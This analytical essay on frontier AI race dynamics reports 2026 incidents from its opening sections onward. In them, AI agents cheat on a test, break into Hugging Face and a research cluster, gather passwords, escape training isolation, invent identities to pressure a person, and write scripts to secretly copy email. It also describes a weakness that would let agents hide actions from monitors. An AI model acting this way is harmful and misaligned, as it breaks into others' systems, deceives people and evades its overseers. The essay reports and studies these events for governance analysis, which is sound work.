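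The agents were trying to cheat on the test. It had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks discussed on the board. The agents soon worked out how to produce the answers without solving the tasks. Their recorded reasoning shows that they expected the scoring program to check their method too, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly for clues about that program. OpenAI's version of the program did not check the method, so the attack could not have raised their scores.

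This was misalignment in the sense that matters to the urgency argument. The agents' goal was a test score rather than power, though some began gathering passwords and access useful to the group but largely unrelated to their own tasks. Others refused to take part and called the attack unethical in their reasoning. But of the 533 agents active on the board as the attack grew, more than 90 percent quickly joined.

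OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents before they broke into Hugging Face on 11 July. In late May one of its teams noticed an agent using a message board and saw agents reaching the internet without permission. On 5 July, after an outage, security staff closed the gaps they knew about, and the tests soon resumed. The managers of that response did not know about the message board or did not see why it mattered. By 8 July the agents had built a new board.

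Hugging Face noticed the break-in before OpenAI did. It announced the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI's own alarm went off on 19 July, by which time its agents had also gained full control of one of its research clusters. OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face break-in the next day and went public on 21 July. OpenAI took about eight days to detect the attack and two more to disclose it.

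OpenAI had the means to catch this earlier. It already had programs that monitor a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but it was not running them on these tests, which were its most dangerous. It later found that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. OpenAI had also run the test without the standard software and instructions that it uses for ordinary ChatGPT customers. When it repeated the test with them, the models' tendency to attack infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100.

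Good intentions were not enough at OpenAI, as in the nuclear commands that Sagan studied. OpenAI's managers may have cared a great deal about safety, but the people in charge of the July response did not know what another team had seen in May.

The outside investigation by Wijk and colleagues looked mostly at the week from 7 to 13 July, and did not examine the earlier incidents or OpenAI's planned repairs. The investigators took no payment from OpenAI, and they state that the company removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they say so. The account of the missed warnings comes from OpenAI. It is believable because it embarrasses the company, but no outsider has confirmed that it is complete.

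### Break-ins at Anthropic, Meta and Google

On 30 July, Anthropic announced that its models had hacked three organisations during security tests. The Associated Press's *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026) reports that the company found the cases by reviewing more than 141,000 test runs. Anadolu Agency reported that the tests dated back to April, so Anthropic may have missed a break-in for up to three months.

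Meta disclosed on 5 August that a mistake in a test had let one of its models onto the internet, where it hacked another company. On 18 September, Google confirmed that its Gemini model had hacked three companies in May. The four companies with the highest scores in the AI Safety Index therefore all had models that broke into other people's computers in 2026.

Three of the four developers (Anthropic, Meta and Google) had used the same contractor, a security firm called Irregular, to run the tests. Irregular's spokesperson linked Meta's case to the fault that Anthropic had already disclosed. Shared suppliers are another reason to doubt that developers' risks are independent.

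One of OpenAI's agents also got into an Australian government portal for Medicare statistics on 18 June. The portal held totals for health spending and drug subsidies, and the government said the agent had not accessed personal information. OpenAI later found that its agents had used the websites of two American agencies, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Census Bureau, in unexpected ways, apparently without breaking into them.

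Two incidents involving Anthropic models became public in October. In one, a small model practising tasks on random websites sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder, which their system marked as spam. In the other, more worrying case, during a test by Britain's AISI, Mythos 5 invented identities to press a real person into accepting malicious software. Anthropic found it very difficult to steer the model away from the attack, even by telling it that the people were real.

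The public learned of these incidents after delays that ranged from days to months:

| Incident | When it happened | When it became public | Who made it public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's model hacks three companies | May | 18 September | Google, after *The Wall Street Journal* asked |
| OpenAI agent enters the Medicare portal | 18 June | 24 September | Australia's prime minister |
| OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 16 July | Hugging Face, then OpenAI on 21 July |
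| Anthropic's model sends the police a false tip | 18 July | 9 October | Anthropic |
| Anthropic's model invents identities | summer | 23 October | Anthropic |

OpenAI was quickest to disclose the case in which the victim had already gone public and secrecy would have been hard to keep. It took 14 weeks to disclose the Medicare case, and Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, complained that this was too slow. Anthropic took 12 weeks to disclose the police tip, but it volunteered an incident that outsiders might never have traced to it. The dates don't show how long each company knew about an incident before disclosing it.

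### Why the leaders have more incidents on record

The Associated Press timeline, which runs to 24 October, includes no break-ins by models from xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek or Z.ai. This is weak evidence that those companies are safer. Anthropic found three incidents in 141,000 runs, or about one in 47,000. If another company had the same rate but reviewed only 1,000 runs, it would have about a 2 percent chance of finding any incidents. A company that reviewed no runs would learn of an incident only if a victim complained.

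Weaker models may also have fewer incidents because their attempts to break in fail. A fair comparison would be based on how followers manage agents as capable as those OpenAI was testing in July 2026. If open-weight models stay six to seven months behind on cyber skills, that comparison will be possible in early 2027. By then followers will have had OpenAI's published account of its mistakes for several months, so they will have less excuse for repeating them.

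For now, companies are easier to compare on how hard they look for incidents and how much they tell the public. The leaders do better on this, and they also get better grades for disclosure in the index. OpenAI disclosed six more incidents on 16 September and set up a new process for reporting safety problems inside the company, as Fried and Sabin (2026) reported in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*. By late October it had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). But a high rank doesn't guarantee openness, since Google said nothing until a journalist asked.

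Openness can also hurt a developer. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the state of California sued OpenAI in November, alleging 80 incidents of "loss of control" and a culture that put growth ahead of safety. The allegations may prove justified. But if courts and the public judge companies by the number of known incidents, a company that never searches its records will look better than one that does.

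### Pauses and withheld models

OpenAI paused parts of its work twice in 2026. After the Hugging Face attack, it stopped reinforcement learning, the training that rewards successful behaviour, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It also held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. Fortune (2026) reports that smaller-scale training and testing continued.

The second pause followed an escape on 20 September, when a model in training used a configuration error to reach an outside chatbot. This time OpenAI stopped both training and testing of its most capable models. It resumed on 1 October, 11 days later, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

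OpenAI also limited what it released. On 1 September it announced that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level of cyber risk in its safety framework, and that only a small group of testers would be able to use the model's full cyber abilities. Later that month it shelved the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. The model was much better at completing tasks, but OpenAI's researchers were concerned about its unauthorised behaviour.

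Anthropic announced on 31 August that it had halted outside cyber tests and paused its riskier reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks. It has also delayed pretraining its new frontier models, the first stage of building them, by six weeks. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that Anthropic said it made this decision independently of any safety incidents.

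Critics can argue that the companies showed restraint only after doing harm. OpenAI kept training its models after the warning signs in late May and restarted its cyber tests within days of the July outage. It paused only after its agents had attacked another company and the attack had become public. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warnings that OpenAI missed or did not act on.

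Harm was one trigger for the August pause, but the pause also followed early evidence that Astra might reach the Critical level, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. In September OpenAI stopped more of its work than it had in August, although it had reported no serious damage from the escape. It held GPT-6.1 Astra back from release because of how the model behaved in internal tests. That is the clearest case of restraint, because OpenAI gave up a better product in response to a warning.

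Both readings fit a company that learned from an accident and then began stopping sooner. That is an improvement, but a developer can learn this way only if the first accident is survivable. On the blog Planned Obsolescence, one of the investigators of the Hugging Face attack called it a major warning shot that might be the last.

OpenAI's two pauses add up to 25 days, in which the best score on Epoch AI's index would normally rise by about one point. That is enough for a company to lose first place when rivals are nearly level. The pauses are therefore some evidence that real companies are more careful than the race model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman implies for leads this short. But none of the pauses with a known length lasted more than six weeks, so they don't show whether a leader would wait six months if a safety problem took that long to solve.

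### Changes since October

OpenAI now detects trouble much faster. Its monitoring flagged the September escape within 15 minutes, and a staff member began reviewing the alert three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that OpenAI has also built a control that can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of a stop order.

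OpenAI has also cut off live internet access while it trains its frontier models. This brings it closer to the isolation that Yudkowsky asked for in 2017, but only after two escapes. After the July attack, OpenAI had already reduced the number of services through which a model might reach the internet, but this first round of repairs evidently left a good deal undone. When OpenAI later set its own agents to attack the remaining services, they found weaknesses in almost every one, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. OpenAI fixed these weaknesses before it resumed training.

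On 22 October, two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, reported several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. OpenAI told the groups that it had fixed everything that affected its production safeguards. The Straits Times reports that the groups had not verified the fixes.

In mid-November OpenAI signed agreements for four groups (METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire) to assess its safety work from inside the company. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September that such assessors would have employee-like access. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the groups seemed free to talk to staff and that none could read the company's internal messages (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program;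 researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen the arrangement.

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the programme but agrees that it falls short of Altman's promise. He quotes Apollo's terms, which let OpenAI remove confidential information from the published findings, but not findings merely because they are unfavourable. Apollo may explain how any removals affect its conclusions. No follower in the AI Safety Index is known to accept this much outside scrutiny, but OpenAI still controls much of what the assessors see.

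The incidents have continued. On 18 November OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient. The agent never ran them, and OpenAI is unsure why it wrote them, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*. The delay to GPT-6.1 Astra may have improved the product, since its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, cheated the least of the models in Gray Swan's tests.

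### Careful enough to act

Even if every developer who catches up would be less careful than the leader, the leader could still be wrong to act on that premise. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI writes that during research "we cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm", so it relies heavily on isolating its models. It also wants developers to write structured safety documents before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning. But OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* describes documents as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power as a goal. One of the most careful developers in the world therefore says that it can't yet prove its own training runs are safe.

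A pivotal act would remove much of the protection that OpenAI now depends on. An AI can't disable other developers' chips or computers from inside a sealed cluster. It would also need permission to break into other people's systems, which these agents did without permission in 2026. Monitoring might still work, but deciding to stop would be harder. A company that shuts down a suspicious test loses a few days' work, but shutting down a pivotal act halfway could leave its rivals frightened, angry and still able to build dangerous AI.

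The leader would also have to judge its own risk correctly. In the earlier example, waiting carries a 41 percent risk, so a leader that estimates its own risk at 30 percent should act only if that estimate is less than 11 percentage points too low. A developer that took eight days to notice its own agents' attack on another company could easily misjudge the risk of something nobody has tried by more than that.

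## What happens when each developer believes it is the most careful

A leader that thinks its rivals are less careful than they really are will overestimate the danger of waiting. If its rivals make the same mistake about the leader, each developer has a reason to hurry in order to protect the world from the others.

### The saviour premium

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, a preprint he revised in May 2026, models two developers that are both nearly ready to deploy AGI. Let V be the value of the AGI to whoever deploys first, I the cost of deploying it, and D the harm that a catastrophe would do to each developer. The AGI is safe with probability π. The first to deploy takes the whole prize, so its expected payoff is

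πV − (1 − π)D − I.

The other developer gets no prize but suffers any catastrophe all the same, so its expected payoff is −(1 − π)D.

When the two are equally safe, the term for catastrophe is the same in both payoffs and cancels out. Going first is then better whenever V is greater than I/π, however large D is. But a developer may believe that its own chance of success, π_self, is higher than its rival's, π_rival. In that case going first is better by

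π_self·V − I + D(π_self − π_rival).

Tan calls the last term the saviour premium, which is the harm the developer expects to prevent by not letting its rival go first.

Suppose deploying costs I = 10, a catastrophe does D = 1,000 in harm, and a developer puts its own chance of success at π_self = 0.8. If it thinks its rival is equally safe, it prefers to go first only if the prize is worth more than 12.5. If it thinks the rival's chance of success is 79 percent instead of 80, the premium on going first is 10, which covers the cost of deploying, and the threshold falls to zero. The developer would then deploy an almost worthless AGI to keep its rival from deploying one. The premium also grows with D, so a developer that fears catastrophe more has a stronger motive to hurry.

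Each developer can believe that it is the safer one, but if both do, at least one of them is wrong. Nothing in the model corrects the mistake, because each developer acts on its own estimate.

When the prize is larger, it matters less whether a developer believes it is slightly safer than its rival. If V = 100, deploying has an expected payoff of −130, compared with −200 for letting an equally safe rival deploy. The developer therefore deploys first even without a believed advantage, although it expects a loss. It would let a rival go first only if it thought the rival was clearly safer. For example, if it put the rival's chance of success at 90 percent, letting the rival deploy would have an expected payoff of −100, which is better than −130.

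These comparisons assume that the rival will deploy if the developer doesn't. If neither deployed, both would get zero, which is much better than −130. Tan treats the rival's acceleration as the default because the race he models is already under way. He contrasts this with a 2025 RAND paper by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which developers choose beforehand whether to race. In that paper, mutual restraint can be stable if the harm from misalignment would exceed the benefit of going first.

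To see how much depends on this assumption, let q be the probability that the rival deploys if the developer waits, and suppose that otherwise nobody deploys. With equal safety and V = 100, waiting is worth −200q, so it is the better choice whenever q is below 65 percent. Believing it has a one-point safety advantage lowers the developer's threshold only to 62 percent, while a ten-point advantage lowers it to 43 percent. To justify deploying, a developer therefore needs to believe both that its rival is less safe and that the rival will deploy regardless, though a stronger belief in either one makes up for a weaker belief in the other.

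Waiting could also make the AGI safer. Tan assumes that the chance of success rises with the time t spent on safety research, as 1 − e^(−λt), where λ is the speed of learning. If a given amount of time yields an 80 percent chance, doubling it would raise the chance to 96 percent. Deploying would then be worth +46 to the first developer instead of −130, if the delay did not lower the payoff. If two developers each rush to deploy before the other, both lose this improvement.

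Tan proposes sharing the prize, so that coming second is less bad. If the developers are equally safe and split the prize equally, neither gains by going first. But his formulas imply that sharing does not remove the saviour premium. With an equal split and a believed advantage of one point, going first in the example is still better by 0.005V, so the developer deploys however small the prize. Tan also proposes a large deposit that a developer forfeits if it deploys without independent safety certification. The deposit would also deter a would-be saviour, but it would have to be 2D to fully solve the problem, and Tan accepts that nobody could pay that much.

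### Companies founded as the careful alternative

Several of the leading developers were started because someone had doubts about an existing one. In May 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that the development of AI almost certainly couldn't be stopped, and that it would be good for someone other than Google to build it first. The two men and others founded OpenAI that December, and the email later became public through Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI.

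OpenAI in turn produced three rivals. Dario Amodei and several colleagues left and founded Anthropic in 2021. Musk left in 2018 and launched xAI in 2023. Tan describes xAI as a response to what Musk saw as misaligned AI from OpenAI and Google. Ilya Sutskever, who had helped lead OpenAI's team for controlling very powerful AI, resigned in May 2024. The next month he co-founded Safe Superintelligence, which promised to protect its safety work from short-term commercial pressure.

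Founders may have other motives, such as money or a wish to be in charge, and public statements about safety also help them recruit. Even if all of them were sincere, each new company added a competitor. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, adding a team makes every team less careful, so a new company has to be much safer than the others to offset the effect of its own entry.

Anthropic and xAI both began as supposed improvements on OpenAI, but their grades so far in the AI Safety Index, which does not cover Safe Superintelligence, are far apart. Founders' confidence in their own caution is therefore poor evidence of how careful their company will be, and the leading developer's confidence in its own caution deserves similar doubt.

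### What leading did to Anthropic

Anthropic is the clearest case of a follower that claimed to be more careful and then took the lead. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes the company's original plan as a "Race to the Top". Anthropic would develop safety methods that others could adopt, and its good practices would attract talent, which would press rivals to match them. Amodei asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic. After a few do, he writes, those companies almost always become much more interested in that practice.

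Amodei denies that the plan means "rushing to build safe AI faster than others can build unsafe AI", roughly the reasoning Tan attributes to him. But he admits that the plan works better if Anthropic leads, and that leading speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic's example makes others race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety. If the best practices are still far from good enough, as he thinks, the gain in safety doesn't justify the faster race. He adds that by Amodei's own account a company can also raise others' standards from second place, so the plan doesn't require Anthropic to lead.

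Leading seems to have given Anthropic room for caution at least once, when it held back its model Mythos from February to June 2026. According to *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, Amodei later wrote that this probably lost the company "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". This is what the race models predict of a developer with a comfortable lead. A company defending its record is not the best judge of what it gave up, but four months is longer than most models stay in first place.

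Leading also gave Anthropic more to lose. In the prospectus for its stock market listing, filed in October 2026, Anthropic warned investors that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors and reduce its revenue. Investors who bought shares after reading that warning may accept some delay, but probably not an unlimited amount. In the same month that it began to hold back Mythos, Anthropic also dropped its promise to pause unilaterally.

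### Promises that depend on rivals

That promise had been part of Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, no longer commits the company to pause if it lacks a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, which makes the premise that followers will be less careful a reason for the leader to promise less.

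Other companies had already written similar conditions into their frameworks. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 lets it adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and keep its own safeguards at a more protective level. Google DeepMind warned in its 2025 framework that its adoption of the framework's measures might depend on whether others adopted similar ones, because one company's precautions protect society only if the rest take them too. Under its 2025 framework, Meta assessed whether a model would uniquely enable a catastrophe, so a danger that rivals' models already posed counted for less.

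Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* reports that reviewers for the AI Safety Index thought all four companies had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause near specified danger thresholds. The reviewers called this "moving the goalposts".

The companies' reasoning has some merit. If one of two equally capable developers stops and the other continues, the world may gain only a few weeks, and the less careful developer may end up in the lead. But a company that relies on such a condition has to judge how careful its rivals are, and it has a commercial interest in judging them careless. The condition about a significant lead is also seldom met, since leads are now so short. If two companies each promise to pause only when well ahead, neither promise applies while they are level, which is when developers are least careful in most of the race models.

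A promise to stop if everyone else stops is different, because a company can keep it without deciding who is more careful. Anthropic suggested a joint, verified pause of this kind in June 2026. *Same Song, New Ticker* dismisses the suggestion as a pledge that Anthropic will never have to keep, because at least one rival will always refuse. Another obstacle, according to *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026), is that American antitrust law might forbid competitors to make such an agreement. If so, even companies that all wanted to stop would need the government's help.

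### Whether rivals slow down together

Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that many people inside the companies asked the US government in July to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one became necessary. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, Altman also said that developers might have to pace their work to give society time to adapt, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

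On 12 September Amodei published a fuller proposal, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He argues that a slowdown made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about alignment, but that an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk. He asks companies first to give outside evaluators employee-like access, and then to agree on common standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, he asks governments to seek agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed only to the first step, and the other two depend on other companies and governments.

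In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, Mowshowitz read Amodei's January essay as a commitment to keep racing because others would go ahead regardless. By September, Amodei's emphasis had changed, and he was treating his rivals' conduct as something he could influence.

The first replies were encouraging. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest developers endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. Altman agreed and promised to admit evaluators too. The next day he added that companies need not wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption to begin (*Should frontier AI development slow down?*, The Indian Express). Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the essay pointed towards the "right path forward" and linked it to his own plan for a body that would test frontier models before release (Sharma, 2026, *From AI race to AI brakes*). Musk wrote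 "Dario is right" and repeated an earlier suggestion that competitors examine one another's models before release. *Rivals Sam Altman and Elon Musk Rally Behind Dario Amodei's Call* (IBTimes Australia) notes that he also had a business reason to be friendly, since Anthropic was a major customer for his data centres.

Mark Zuckerberg was less receptive. He implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, and cited Meta's own delay of a Muse model over safety and security concerns as an example of what a company could do by itself. The American and Chinese responses were even less receptive. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that Donald Trump rejected the idea, saying "whoever wins AI wins", and that the Chinese newspaper *Global Times* called it an attempt to hold back China's AI. Amodei had given China some reason for suspicion. The Indian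 Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he insisted a slowdown must not let China overtake, and that he wanted tighter limits on its access to chips.

In Tan's model, a frightening accident raises the developers' estimate of D, which increases the premium on going first for each developer that thinks itself safer. An accident at a rival can also widen the perceived gap in safety. Suppose each developer in the example initially gives both itself and its rival an 80 percent chance of success. If one then lowers its estimate of the other to 75 percent, its premium rises from zero to 50. If it lowers its estimate of itself to 75 percent instead, its premium stays at zero. Amodei recommended the second response when he wrote that every company should act as if the Hugging Face incident had happened to it.

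By December, Anthropic had gone further than its September commitment. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that the company had delayed pretraining its next model, postponed full internal use of another frontier model, and paused the general release of new ones. During the delay, staff found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues. Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it to make future models more capable.

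Outsiders can't easily check any of this. *Same Song, New Ticker* complains that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original pretraining date, and that Anthropic alone decides when the delay ends. It still accepts that the delay is real, because Anthropic mentioned it in the prospectus, where a false statement would carry legal risk. Anthropic also kept releasing products, with Claude Opus 5.5 coming ten days after the September essay and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 in November.

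Amodei wants Congress to impose a waiting period of 60 to 90 days on everyone, so Anthropic's voluntary 14 days is between a sixth and a quarter of what he thinks the industry needs. This roughly measures how much less a worried leader will do alone. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the offer hopelessly small. He supposes there might be six more generations of Claude between the start of self-improvement and critical levels of capability. Six waits of 14 days would add 12 weeks, while six waits of 60 to 90 days would add 12 to 18 months.

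The evidence that rivals slowed down in response is weak. OpenAI did let in outside assessors, but its September training pause followed an escape by one of its own models, so the pause probably would have happened without Amodei's essay. Google shows little sign of slowing down. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) counts four new Gemini 4 frontier models between mid-October and 18 November. Releases are an imperfect guide, since Google had presumably trained some of these models before September, and a company can slow its research while still selling finished products.

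Rivals have also had little time to respond. The prospectus revealed Anthropic's delay on 26 October, and Amodei described it in full only on 30 November. So far the followers have copied less burdensome measures, such as outside assessors, more readily than the delay. That resembles the partial slowdown by rivals in Gan's model. It does not support the assumption that rivals will go ahead at full speed whatever the leader does, or show that a leader can rely on them to stop.

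### Plans to stop everyone else

A developer that thinks its rivals are careless and impossible to persuade may start to plan a pivotal act. In *“Pivotal Act” Intentions*, Andrew Critch writes that he has met at least a dozen people who seriously believe the first AGI developer should shut down all the others by force. He was relieved that the successful companies did not seem to agree. The danger he describes is greatest if several companies hold this view, because each would then have to prepare for an attack by the others.

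Critch warned that such a plan would frighten rivals into taking more risks. Rivals could learn of the plan without a public announcement, because employees change jobs and take what they know with them. OpenAI's history makes this plausible, since the founders of three of its competitors had worked there or helped to start it.

He also expects the plan to damage the company that adopts it. The company would have to hire people willing to treat the rest of the world as an adversary, and neighbouring institutions would stop cooperating with them. As the staff grew, they would find it harder to agree on who "us" was, and new employees who questioned the plan would come under suspicion. Such a company would struggle to notice that it had overrated its own caution, because employees would least trust the colleagues most likely to point this out.

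Critch thinks humanity should develop ways to stop dangerous AI projects in an emergency by destroying computer hardware, for instance with non-nuclear electromagnetic pulses. But he thinks AGI developers should not be the ones who plan to use them, partly because an AGI directing such an attack might itself be deceptive or misaligned. In a follow-up, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, he argues that many institutions acting together could achieve the same result without any one of them carrying out a pivotal act. He concedes that this would require solving a great many coordination problems.

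One commenter replied that the alternative sounds less frightening only because it is vague. Somebody would still control the machines that destroy the hardware, and nobody could be sure that those in control would stay friendly. Le Pogam, a start-up founder quoted by Freedom Bunker, similarly complains that Amodei's proposed laws do nothing to keep the officials who enforce them honest.

Both complaints are fair, and an outside body could abuse such power or use it at the wrong moment. But a body with no AGI project of its own would have no competitive reason to shut a developer down. It could also compare the developers' safety claims with one another, whereas each developer compares its rivals only with its own opinion of itself.
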